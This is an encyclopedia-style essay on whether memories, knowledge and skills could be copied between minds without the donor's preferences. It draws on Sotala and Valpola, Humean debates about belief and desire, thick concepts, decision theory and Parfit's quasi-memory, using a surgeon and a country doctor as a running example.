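# Transferring memories and skills between minds without transferring preferences

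## The question and where it comes from

Selective transfer means copying memories, knowledge or skills from one mind into another without copying the first mind's preferences. Nobody can yet do this with humans. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it as something that might one day be possible through brain implants or uploading, which means running a human mind as software. Researchers can already study parts of the problem by passing patterns of activity between the brains of rats and by copying what one artificial neural network has learned into another.

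A heart surgeon with thirty years of practice remembers hundreds of patients, knows where the coronary arteries tend to differ from the textbook, and can place one stitch while thinking about the next. She also wants to be the most admired surgeon of her generation and has given up a good deal for it. If a machine copied her memories and skill into the brain of a country doctor who wants to look after his neighbours and be home for dinner, he might wake up able to operate and otherwise unchanged. Or he might begin, without quite knowing why, to look for a post at a famous hospital. The surgeon is the donor, the mind that content comes from, and the country doctor is the recipient.

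### Coalescing minds

Sotala and Valpola, two computer scientists working in Finland, raised the question in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) while working out what would happen if brains were connected directly. They used the word "coalescence" for any joining of minds through such connections, from an occasional exchange of information to a full merger. They illustrate its appeal with an economist and a physicist who each hold half of an insight that needs deep knowledge of both fields. Talking helps only if they already suspect that the other's half is relevant, and neither does. An economist with direct access to the physicist's knowledge could simply notice the connection.

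Sotala and Valpola model full merger on the reverse of an existing operation. To relieve severe epilepsy, neurosurgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. On the account they follow, this results in two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. They reason that linking two people's brains on a similar scale should therefore leave one conscious process with access to everything both brains know. They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections, while implants offered hundreds when they wrote.

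The evidence on split brains is more mixed than this, according to *Split-Brain* (2020), a review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues. Perception is largely divided, and most patients cannot say whether a shape to the left of their gaze matches one to the right. But action often stays unified, and patients can report a flash anywhere in view with either hand or in words. The review concludes that nobody can yet tell whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. It also notes that the operation spares the structures beneath the cortex, which still link the two halves. Two strangers' brains have no such links and no shared past, so joining them would be harder than reconnecting the halves of one brain.

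A full merger would not suit the country doctor. Sotala and Valpola expect the merged mind to hold both parties' preferences as well as their knowledge, so he would acquire the surgeon's ambition along with her skill. He needs what they call a special case of coalescence, the copying of memories, in which the recipient takes in what the other mind knows but "retains its own distinctive thought processes". Even that may not be enough, because he could go on thinking in his own way and still find that more and more of his thoughts concerned his reputation.

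Sotala and Valpola favour using an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain that works with it as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. They assume three things about the cerebral cortex: that its areas all run variants of one procedure for processing information, that attention arises from a competition decided by support from other areas, and that the cortex can already move memories, as it does when it takes over memories that first formed in the hippocampus. If these assumptions hold, an exocortex could integrate with a brain and gradually take on its contents. They expect this to take months or even years, because each area has to learn from experience what the signals from its neighbours mean. Someone could then copy all or part of the device's contents.

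Houston (2025), in *Origins of the Term Exocortex*, recounts coining the word earlier, in 1999, as a student of cognitive science. It meant a synthetic layer that would guide attention, correct faulty reasoning and help to maintain goals, which is more intrusive than extra memory. If the surgeon's exocortex only stored what she had learned, a copy of its contents might not include her ambition. But if it also kept her to her goals, it would hold some of that ambition.

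Hopes of sharing memories between people go back even further. In 1986 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined connecting a computer to the severed ends of the corpus callosum. The computer would learn to imitate the traffic between the brain's two halves and eventually take over from them. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) also foresaw selective mergers, in which a person takes in only some of another's memories, each marked with the body in which the event happened. He proposed choosing among memories, but he expected people to share "recollections, skills, attitudes and personalities" and made no attempt to keep the attitudes out.

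Sotala had sketched a version of the idea three years before the joint paper, in a mailing list post titled *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009). Sotala argued there that uploads would share knowledge brain to brain because those who did so would outcompete those who did not, and that closely linked minds would meld into hives. Copies of a single person would find this easiest, since they could trust each other as they trust themselves. The surgeon's ambition is a problem between strangers but not among such copies, because they all start out wanting the same things.

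By 2012 the discussion had widened to include merging with strangers, and Sotala and Valpola list conflicting preferences among the barriers to coalescence. They also worry that someone might build a mind with the wrong preferences and send it to join an enemy's group. Partial copying could avoid some of these problems. A mind that dreads losing its identity will refuse to merge, and a faithful copy of it probably will too, but a partial copy without that dread would not object. Sotala and Valpola thought that copying from an exocortex might transfer memories and skills without "all the desires and preferences", wording that allows for some to be transferred. One of the open questions at the end of their paper is whether anyone could copy a mind's memories and knowledge "without also transferring things such as values, preferences and goals".

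If minds can share knowledge without sharing preferences, they might come to know nearly all the same things and differ only in what they want. Sotala and Valpola suggest that it could then make more sense to speak of preferences than of individuals. But minds that share knowledge will also grow alike in what they want if transferring knowledge also transfers preferences.

### What there is to copy, and what should stay behind

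Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, and the surgeon has them all. Episodic memory is memory of events, such as the afternoon when a graft gave way and she had four minutes to replace it. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the usual course of an artery, which she knows without having to recall where she learned it. Procedural memory is skill, which shows in how she operates.

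A person can have a skill without remembering how they acquired it. Henry Molaison, an American, could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he got better from day to day, although he did not remember having practised. So the idea that the country doctor could receive the surgeon's skill without her memories is at least not absurd. Molaison's case does not show whether the doctor could receive either without her wants.

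Preferences can be core or derived. A mind wants the object of a core preference for its own sake. It has a derived preference because it believes that satisfying it serves a core one, so the derived preference should change when the belief changes. Suppose the surgeon wants admiration for its own sake, and wants a post at a famous hospital because she believes it would bring admiration. Her preference for the post is derived, and she would lose it if the hospital's reputation collapsed. Some derived preferences arise from almost any core preference. In a companion paper of 2012 on the advantages of digital minds, Sotala gives the example of self-preservation, since a mind must continue to exist to pursue whatever it wants. If the doctor wished to stay alive after the transfer, nobody could tell from that alone whether the wish was the doctor's own or the surgeon's.

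Sotala and Valpola describe two minds that merge because both want to promote communism. They study it together, and one becomes convinced that it does not work. If that mind wanted communism only as a means to something else, perhaps ending poverty, it will drop the preference and nothing has gone wrong. The other mind may keep the preference because it wants communism for its own sake or because it interprets the evidence differently, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which reason applies.

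The doctor's wants may change in the same harmless way. He may learn from the surgeon's knowledge that a suture he has always liked often fails to seal, and come to prefer hers. His core preference, that his patients do well, stays the same. The risk is leakage, where the transfer shifts his core preferences towards hers without giving him a reason to change them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any degree of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, his term for a core preference. This is a claim about which minds could exist, so it doesn't show that knowledge can be copied between minds without preferences. A mind with the surgeon's skill and the doctor's modest wants may be possible even if it can't be made by copying from the surgeon into the doctor.

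### Three routes

Sotala and Valpola imagine repositories that hold the memories and knowledge of many minds, and the doctor could consult one as a very fast reference work. He would then learn of the surgeon's ambition only as information about her, much as he would from an autobiography. But he would get only what he thought to ask for, which was also the economist's difficulty, and reading a description of a stitch would not give him the skill to make it.

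In replay, researchers record the pattern of activity in a donor's brain and stimulate the recipient's brain in the same pattern. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had just pressed and, after a delay, press the other one for water. When a mathematical model of the donor's hippocampus indicated that the donor had encoded the lever well, electrodes delivered the corresponding pattern to a recipient doing the same trial in another chamber. The five recipients knew the basic task but had never done it with a long delay. After delays of 8 to 16 seconds, they chose correctly more often with the stimulation than without it, though less often than fully trained rats. The stimulation conveyed only which lever had been pressed in a single trial, and the recipient had just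 pressed that lever itself. Donor and recipient also both wanted water, so the experiment could not show whether a donor's preferences transfer with the pattern.

The most thorough method is to copy the structure that stores the content. In a brain, this is mainly the strengths of the synapses, the connections between nerve cells; in an artificial neural network, it is the weights, numbers that play a similar role. People routinely copy networks this way, since a copy of the weights includes everything the network has learned. Sotala extends the idea to digital minds, which could package a skill as a self-contained module and share it with others, to the extent that skills are modular. It is doubtful that skills in a brain are modular, because one synapse can help store many memories, and there may be no piece of tissue that stores only a surgeon's skill at stitching.

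Biologists have moved stored material between animals in a cruder way. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* describes an experiment in which researchers gave sea slugs a series of tail shocks, which made a protective withdrawal reflex last longer. They then injected RNA from the slugs' nervous systems into untrained slugs, whose reflex lengthened too. It is hard to tell whether the untrained slugs received something like knowledge of a danger or something like a stronger aversion, and much of what the surgeon remembers may be just as hard to classify.

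One route can also lead into another. Sotala and Valpola suggest a light link between a teacher and a student, in which the transfer would begin as shared activity and become structural once the student's synapses had changed.

### When a transfer succeeds

Selective transfer must keep out the donor's core preferences, and the transferred memories and skills must still work. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Copying nothing would keep out a surgeon's ambition, and a faithful copy of her whole brain would preserve her surgical skill.

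Meeting both is harder, because her ambition may have contributed to her skill. Perhaps she slows down near a certain vessel because she once lost a patient there and could not bear what her colleagues thought of her. If the machine copies her movements but omits whatever made her careful, the doctor may have steady hands but not know when to stop. But he has his own reasons to care about his patients, and those might drive the same skill just as well.

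A test would have to cover both conditions. The examiners could watch him operate and then offer him the post at the famous hospital. If he turns it down, that is some evidence that her ambition did not transfer. If he accepts, they still have to find out whether he wants the admiration or has learned from her that only this hospital has the equipment to save one of his neighbours.

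## Whether knowledge and preferences are separate parts of a mind

To find out whether the doctor wants admiration or has only learned something about a hospital, the examiners have to assume that knowing and wanting are different things. Many philosophers think they are, and trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". On this view, reasoning shows people how to get what they want but cannot, on its own, give them new desires.

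### Beliefs, desires and states that might be both

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world because its function is to represent how things are. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* defines the function of a desire as making the world fit the mind. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, and rewriting the list won't correct it. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the notes.

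Michael Smith, the best-known modern defender of the Humean view, explained the metaphor as a difference in how beliefs and desires behave. Someone who believes that an artery is clear tends to lose that belief on seeing a blockage, while someone who wants the artery to be clear tends to keep the desire and do something about the blockage.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the Humean view on which action always requires a desire, and the only other mental state it requires is a belief about how to satisfy that desire. He also holds that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from a desire. If that is right, a doctor who received only the surgeon's beliefs could reason his way to new derived preferences but never to a new core preference. Preferences could still leak, though, because people also come to want things without reasoning. A vivid memory of applause,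 for example, might make him want it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether core preferences, the things a person wants for their own sake, are open to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of why they are and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If such an account succeeds, something the surgeon knows might give the doctor a good reason to change a core preference, and that change would not count as leakage.

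Other critics of Hume think that a single state, called a "besire", can be both a belief and a desire. The usual example is a moral judgment. When the surgeon judges that it would be wrong to leave a bleeding patient, her judgment may both describe the situation and move her to stay. If so, a machine cannot copy the belief without the desire, because they are the same state.

Smith argued that besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent because no state could have both directions of fit. A set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare answers that this confuses what the belief is about with what the desire is for. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism. Evidence that racism exists would not count against the belief, and it would give the person a reason to act on the desire, so no contradiction arises. The notes conclude that Smith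 is left with an argument from simplicity, that besires explain nothing that ordinary beliefs and desires don't.

*Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* argues against besires, single mental states that are both beliefs and desires, on the grounds that a change in the body can end the desire while the belief survives. After twenty hours on her feet, a surgeon may still believe that she ought to look in on a patient but have no desire to do it. If the desire can end without the belief, the two are separate states. This is encouraging for selective transfer, but it shows only that tiredness can separate them, and a copying machine may not be able to.

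*Appetitive besires and the fuss about fit* defends besires without relying on moral judgments. It starts from bodily appetites and the hypothesis that they are a kind of perceptual experience. On this view, a hungry person's experience of food would itself both inform and motivate them. This version is a bigger problem for the country doctor, because he could do without the surgeon's moral opinions, but her skill depends on how an open chest looks to her. If perceptions can motivate, some of what motivates her may be part of what she sees.

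Selective transfer would be hopeless if desires were beliefs about what is good, because copying all of the surgeon's beliefs would also copy her desires. David Lewis stated this idea in terms of decision theory, which describes a rational agent by how probable and how desirable they find each possibility. Under what he called the Desire-as-Belief Thesis, an agent desires an outcome exactly as strongly as they believe a related claim, which can be read as the claim that the outcome is good. *Desire Beyond Belief* recounts that Lewis then refuted the thesis and that others added results against similar theses.

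A simple version of the refutation starts from the assumption that the surgeon desires a promotion exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. Learning that she has got it does not change how desirable it is, since she was already assessing what it would be like to have it. So the news cannot change how strongly she believes it is good either, which means that the two claims, that she has the promotion and that it is good, must be statistically independent. But suppose she learns only that at least one of them is true. If she then found out that she had not been promoted, she would have to conclude that the promotion was good. The claims are no longer independent, so the thesis cannot hold through ordinary changes of evidence. Some philosophers still defend versions they think escape this problem, but the simplest argument that selective transfer is impossible fails.

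### Whether cruelty can be described neutrally

The surgeon would express much of what she knows about her trade in words like "reckless", "timid" and "botched". Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, because they combine a description with an evaluation. "Cruel" and "brave" are standard examples, while "good" and "wrong" are thin. Williams said that whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, and that such concepts also guide action. Whether an act was cruel, for example, depends on what happened, and its cruelty is often a reason not to do it. If the description and the evaluation are inseparable, the doctor cannot acquire the surgeon's concept of a timid operation without her contempt for timidity.

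John McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody can learn to apply a thick concept, such as bravery, without understanding the attitude it expresses. Pekka Väyrynen sets out the reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. If a thick concept were a neutral description with an attitude attached, people could learn from the description alone which things it covers. McDowell asks readers to imagine an outsider trying to do this in a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. The outsider could memorise every act the members had called brave and still not know whether they would call the next one brave, because the acts may have nothing in common except what the members see in them. Similarly, a doctor could have a complete list of the operations a surgeon thought timid and still not know whether the surgeon would think a new one timid.

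Simon Blackburn answers that there are only loaded words, which people commonly use to praise or blame but whose meaning contains no evaluation. Väyrynen has also argued that the evaluation belongs to how people use such words. An atheist can know perfectly well what believers call blasphemous and not mind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers also think that a thick word can express praise in one context and blame in another. Someone could even keep a concept and reverse its evaluation. For example, the doctor might learn to recognise a timid operation exactly as the surgeon does, but think it the best kind.

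Stephan Burton defends the separation differently. On his analysis, "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description and the evaluation are distinct parts of the meaning, but the description does not settle which instances count as selfish, so McDowell's outsider would still misapply the word. This analysis succeeds in defending the view that thick concepts have separable parts, but it is less useful to the doctor. She wants to apply the surgeon's concepts to patients she has never seen, and on Burton's analysis she would need the surgeon's evaluations to do so.

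However, the doctor might not have to share the surgeon's evaluations. McDowell's argument requires the outsider to understand the community's attitude, and a person can understand an attitude without adopting it. A historian of duelling can learn to predict which insults a French officer would have thought worth dying for without coming to share that view. Likewise, the doctor might use a model of the surgeon's evaluations as information about her. The argument from thick concepts doesn't establish whether a brain can run such a model day after day without being influenced by it, which is a question for psychologists.

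A transfer does not have to rely on a description of the skill either. Something in the surgeon's brain recognises timid operations, and a working copy of it would recognise new ones, even if nobody could say what timid operations have in common. But if the surgeon recognises timidity partly by feeling contempt, a faithful copy would make the doctor feel contempt too.

Philippa Foot proposed an even closer connection between facts and evaluations. She argued that someone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. On her view, even a machine that copied only neutral facts would commit the doctor to some of the surgeon's evaluations. The usual reply applies the same reasoning to words whose values many people reject. Someone can accept that a dance others call lewd is an overt sexual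 display, yet decline to condemn it. This may not refute Foot, because a word can still apply to something when a person refuses to use it. But it does show that people can accept the facts without adopting the attitude, which is what matters for a transfer.

### Possible minds and existing minds

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could coexist with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, but people often extend the thesis to bodies of knowledge. Extended this way, it can look like a proof that selective transfer would work. The Humean view supports the thesis, because if beliefs never motivate by themselves, then knowledge alone cannot give anyone a goal. The thesis does not depend on that view, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might have other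 desires strong enough to override them, or might never acquire those beliefs.

He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to the doctor, who is intelligent enough to hold any goal that a surgeon could.

But Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, while selective transfer requires separating a combination that already exists. A baker can choose almost any amount of sugar for a cake but can't remove it after baking. Bostrom notes that a combination may be logically possible without being easy to build. He also suggests that a digital mind made from a faithful copy of a human brain might inherit that human's motivations, although the copying could corrupt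 them. Copying a mind would therefore transfer its goals by default.

Orthogonality could also be true even if knowledge and preferences can't be separated in an existing mind. Engineers might try for a century to separate a surgeon's knowledge from her ambition and fail, yet still be able to build a mind from scratch with the same knowledge and different ambitions.

### Three places where a preference might sit

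Leaving the surgeon's preferences behind requires knowing where they are. Sotala and Valpola did not say, but Sotala's *Book review* (2013) gives an answer in discussing *Mindmelding*, a book by the philosopher William Hirstein.

Hirstein disputes the belief that conscious states are private to the person who has them. If they were, and no physical state is private, conscious states could not be physical. He argues that one person could experience another's conscious states if their brains were connected in the right way. In his account, the brain prepares sensory information in stages, much as it reduces a mix of wavelengths to a few usable colours. The final result, which he identifies with conscious states, appears mainly in the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Executive processes in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, then use it to plan, decide and deal with anything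 new. Hirstein proposes connecting one person's temporal lobes to another's prefrontal cortex, so that both would experience what the first person's brain had prepared.

Sotala uses this division to sort preferences into three groups. Some are implicit in habits. Others are in the processes that prepare what people perceive, which attach good or bad feelings to certain things and ideas before people think about them. The rest are in the executive processes, and show in what people do when a situation is new or their wants conflict.

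The surgeon's preference for prestige is present in her habits, her feelings and her decisions. She reads the hospital rankings before breakfast without deciding to. The name of a famous hospital gives her a small lift, and a village surgery looks dreary to her before she goes inside. When an operation on a head of state is scheduled for a day she had promised to an old patient, she chooses the head of state.

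If Hirstein is right, the executive part should be the easiest to leave behind. The doctor would keep his own prefrontal cortex and, faced with the same clash, could keep the promise. But he would be deciding from material her brain had prepared. If he saw an operating theatre through her temporal lobes, he would probably feel her excitement at a rare case, and her dread near the blood vessel where she once lost a patient. Signals also travel from the prefrontal cortex back to the areas that prepare perceptions, so her aims may already have affected what she notices, and leaving out her executive processes would not remove that influence.

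The surgeon's skill also draws on all three. Sewing is largely habit, but she had no habit to rely on when the graft gave way and she had four minutes to act. Without her executive processes, the doctor would have to improvise with his own. He might do it well, since he is used to emergencies and would have her knowledge, but his skill would not be quite the same as hers.

The boundaries also move as people learn. Hirstein describes how executive processes handle a task while it is new, and how other areas take it over as people improve. Suppose the surgeon, when she was young, chose the hardest way of doing a repair because her seniors admired it, and now does it that way without thinking. A machine that copied the routine to the doctor would pass on a result of her ambition, but he could perform the repair for the rest of his life without caring who admired it. Sotala counts habits as preferences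 because they show what people value in practice, but a habit can outlast the desire that produced it and need not involve a core preference.

Sotala makes this proposal in a book review, as material for someone who wants to work out what preferences are, and no experiment supports it. It suggests that a phrase like "the surgeon's ambition" may cover several things that a machine would have to find separately. These things may also conflict, as when a smoker reaches for a cigarette out of habit, feels disgusted by the smell and is determined to stop.

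### Which probabilities are the knowledge

If the surgeon's mind consists of probabilities and desirabilities, as in decision theory, a machine could copy the probabilities and leave the desirabilities alone. This division seems cleaner, but more than one pair of probabilities and desirabilities can fit all her preferences, so her preferences alone may not determine which probabilities to copy.

The question arises most clearly in a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. As Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, people rank propositions, such as "the patient improves", roughly by how much they would welcome the news. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

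Suppose the surgeon has tried a new operation, after which the patient will improve, stay the same or get worse. On one account of her mind, she gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/3 each and desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. On another, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the desirabilities are 2/3, 0 and −2. The table gives the desirability of every piece of news she could receive.

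| News about the patient | With even odds | With hopeful odds |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | 1 | 2/3 |
| Improves or stays the same | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| Improves or gets worse | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Stays the same or gets worse | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Gets worse | −1 | −2 |

The order is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from the surgeon's ranking whether she thinks improvement and harm are equally likely and cares about them equally, or thinks improvement is three times as likely as harm and minds harm three times as much as she welcomes improvement.

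These two belong to a family with one member for each number *c* between −1 and 1. Each member gives the three outcomes probabilities of (1 + *c*)/3, 1/3 and (1 − *c*)/3, and replaces every desirability *U* with *U*/(1 + *cU*). The ranking stays the same because the new desirability always rises when the old one does. When *c* is 0 the odds are even, and when *c* is 1/2 they are the hopeful ones. The surgeon's probability of improvement could be anything between zero and two-thirds. The three outcomes only illustrate Bolker's theorem, which concerns a richer set of propositions where each one divides into finer ones without end. Broome gives the same formula for the general case.

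The choice matters once someone else uses the probabilities. Suppose the doctor values improvement at 1, no change at 0 and harm at −2. With the even odds, the operation is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so he should not operate. With the hopeful odds, it is worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so he should. Both sets of odds fit the surgeon's preferences equally well, so a machine that worked only from those preferences would have no grounds for choosing which to give him.

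One solution is to assume that there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. If the surgeon's desirabilities ran from −1,000 to 1,000, *c* would have to lie within a thousandth of zero. If they had no limit in either direction, *c* would have to be exactly zero, and her probabilities would be fixed. But Broome points out that nobody has given a clear account of what is special about preferences of this kind, so it would be hard to tell whether the surgeon has them.

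The statistician Leonard Savage's theory derives exact probabilities from people's preferences, but it requires them to rank every possible bet, including bets that nobody could arrange, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Jeffrey left out such bets because they require people to imagine causes that do not exist, so his theory determines probabilities less exactly. In Savage's theory, if somebody would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, they think the first event is more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to them whatever happens, an assumption known as state-independent utility.

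*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example of how the assumption can fail, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops it. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out.

In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live, but he would become more cautious about money if she died. Baccelli models this by having him value a sum at its square root if she dies and at its full amount if she lives. Mr Smith can bet either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is 100, he bets on the unlikely event, because that bet is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. If the prize is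 9, he bets on her death, because that bet is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9. His choices therefore don't consistently show which event he thinks is more likely. In another version, he would renounce worldly goods if she died, so money would be a burden to him, and he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

In those cases, the decision theorist would at least notice that something was wrong. Suppose instead that money would be worth half as much to Mr Smith after his wife's death. His bets would then be consistent, and the decision theorist would infer from them that he gave her a two-in-three chance of surviving when he really thought it was one in two. A machine that learned from such bets would copy some of his love for his wife as if it were medical knowledge.

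Changing the prize does not necessarily help. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, considers prizes in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on what happens. A fixed sum in one currency and a fixed sum in the other cannot both keep the same value whatever happens, and the probabilities a theorist infers depend on which currency the theorist treats as constant. Savage had found two seemingly equivalent sets of preferences with different probabilities, and the paper traces that puzzle to the same cause.

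Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as what Mr Smith would prefer in situations he could never face. Another option is to ask people directly which of two events they are more confident of. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, proves that under certain conditions these comparisons and preferences together determine a single set of probabilities. If the surgeon knows what she believes, she could settle the matter by saying whether she thinks improvement is more likely than harm.

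A machine that read the surgeon's brain might not have to ask her. If her brain represents how likely harm is separately from how bad it would be, there is a fact about what probability she assigns to harm, and the machine could copy that estimate without copying how bad she thinks harm would be. But a brain could also store only the combined result, as a stronger or weaker inclination to operate, and habits may work this way. Then no part of that store would correspond to a probability of 1/3 rather than 1/6, and the doctor could not receive the surgeon's estimate without also receiving her inclination.

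## Copying a memory without the rest of the mind

Memories may combine things in a similar way. When the surgeon remembers the afternoon a graft gave way, she remembers where the blood was coming from and being afraid, partly because her old professor was watching. The doctor could use her memory of the source of the bleeding, but he has no use for her memory of the professor. Whether he could have one without the other depends on how closely a memory is tied to the mind that formed it.

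Philosophers came to this question by asking what makes someone the same person over time. Many read John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, as answering that memory does. Joseph Butler objected that this is circular. People can remember only their own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes that the person remembering is the one who had the experience.

### Jane's memories of Venice

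Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, avoided the circle by introducing quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the definition that most later writers use. A person has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if

1. they seem to remember having an experience,
2. someone did have this experience, and
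3. their apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

Ordinary memories meet all three conditions, so they are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. The third condition matters because information can pass between people in many ways. Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, retells a story from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. His brother Michael told him that they had both been away at the time, and that Sacks had been enthralled by a vivid letter about it from another brother, David. Sacks seemed to remember an experience that David really had, and his apparent memory did come from that experience, but through a letter, which is presumably the wrong kind of way. The doctor could acquire the same sort of false memory from the surgeon's autobiography.

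In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces, the lasting brain changes that store memories, into Jane's brain. She wakes up seeming to remember the cries of gulls, light on green water and a white church against a thundercloud. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes to Venice. She also seems to remember a bolt of lightning forking and striking both the bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul remembers this too and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit says Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul.

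With a copy of one of Paul's memories, Jane may seem to remember a child running towards her, but Parfit thinks she need not be misled into believing that it happened to her. People normally believe that their memories are of their own experiences. He argues that this belief is separable from the memory, and that someone in Jane's position would stop forming it automatically. If she seemed to remember shaving a beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror, she would know that the experience was his. But she might also vividly remember a tune and never find out which of them had heard it.

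Remembering the operation may help Jane correct false beliefs, but it is less useful against desires. If she catches herself thinking that she has been to Venice, she can recall that the memory was copied. But suppose Paul loves the city and Jane wakes up longing to go back. A longing is neither true nor false, so learning its source does not show her that it is mistaken, and it may persist. Parfit describes Jane receiving only sights and sounds, so his example leaves open whether Paul's feelings about Venice would be copied too.

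Parfit's account of personal identity also includes lasting desires and intentions. Philosophy of Play's *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity* points out that he suggests defining quasi-versions of these in the same way, but never explicitly defines them. Following his pattern, a person would have a quasi-desire if their desire depended, in the right kind of way, on someone having had it before. If the surgeon's ambition were accidentally copied along with the memory, the doctor would have a quasi-desire to be admired.

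### Losing too much or bringing too much

Marya Schechtman argued in 1990 that quasi-memory oversimplifies what memories contain. Her first premise is that what it is like to remember an event depends on the rest of the person's life and psychology. The surgeon remembers the old man at the window of the operating theatre as her professor, who taught her to tie knots and doubted that she would ever be good enough. Schechtman's second premise is that the recipient's mind lacks these connections. If the copy left them out, the doctor would remember an unknown man looking through a window. If it reproduced them, he would seem to remember a teacher he never had. Schechtman says that the first copy would lose what makes memory relevant to personal identity, and that the second would be a delusion unless the doctor and the surgeon were the same person. She concludes that quasi-memory cannot explain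 personal identity without assuming it.

Removing only the part of the memory that identifies its owner would not help. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, quote her view that the "mineness" of a mental state "cannot be separated from its content". The professor, the window and the feel of the instruments would still imply a life the doctor has not lived.

Schechtman's dilemma is also a problem for selective transfer, since it suggests that a copied memory will either contain too little to be useful or bring much of the donor's mind with it. But the doctor needs less from the memory than Parfit does. Parfit needs quasi-memory to preserve whatever connects a person to their own past. The doctor can do without that connection as long as he can still see where the blood was coming from. A fuller copy doesn't have to delude him either. If he knows about the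 transfer, he can attribute the professor in the memory to the surgeon, just as Jane attributes the beard to Paul.

Richard Wollheim's objection, in *The Thread of Life* (1984), is that people who remember an event from the inside tend to feel again what they felt at the time, and that their past keeps influencing them in this way. If so, a full copy of the surgeon's memory would tend to make the doctor anxious about the professor's opinion whenever he recalled the operation, even if he knew that this was her professor, not his.

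John McDowell objected that Parfit's account has to make sense independently of the idea of a person who continues through time. He doubted that it could, because he doubted that anyone can conceive of thinking that occurs without a thinker, as a state of the weather does. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, replies that he is asking what the existence of a person consists in, not analysing the concept of a person. He compares persons to nations, whose existence may consist in people interacting on a territory, although most claims about nations do not mean the same as any claim about people. He also asks readers to imagine beings who have concepts of bodies and of connected series of thoughts, but no concept of anyone who thinks them. If the idea of such beings is coherent, they could understand his account before learning what a person is.

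Roache accepts a version of McDowell's objection that quasi-memory, as Parfit introduced it, depends on the idea of ordinary memory and so cannot replace it. But she thinks Parfit's main conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival, requires only a weaker notion, which she had defended in *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006). There she explains that someone with a quasi-memory of doing something cannot infer that they did it, only that somebody did. This would be enough for the doctor, who wants to learn from the surgeon's operations and does not need to have performed them. He also already has the concept of a person. McDowell may be right that quasi-memory cannot explain what persons are, but that would not prevent anyone from copying a memory from one person to another.

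### Memories that could be true of someone else

Sven Bernecker calls Schechtman's view "constitutive holism" and rejects it. He is an externalist about mental content, meaning he thinks that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's relations to their physical and social surroundings. On this view, the surgeon's memory of an artery is about that artery partly because she dealt with it and learned the word "artery" from people who deal with arteries. If a copy preserved these relations, the doctor's memory could be about the same artery even if he shared few of her other thoughts.

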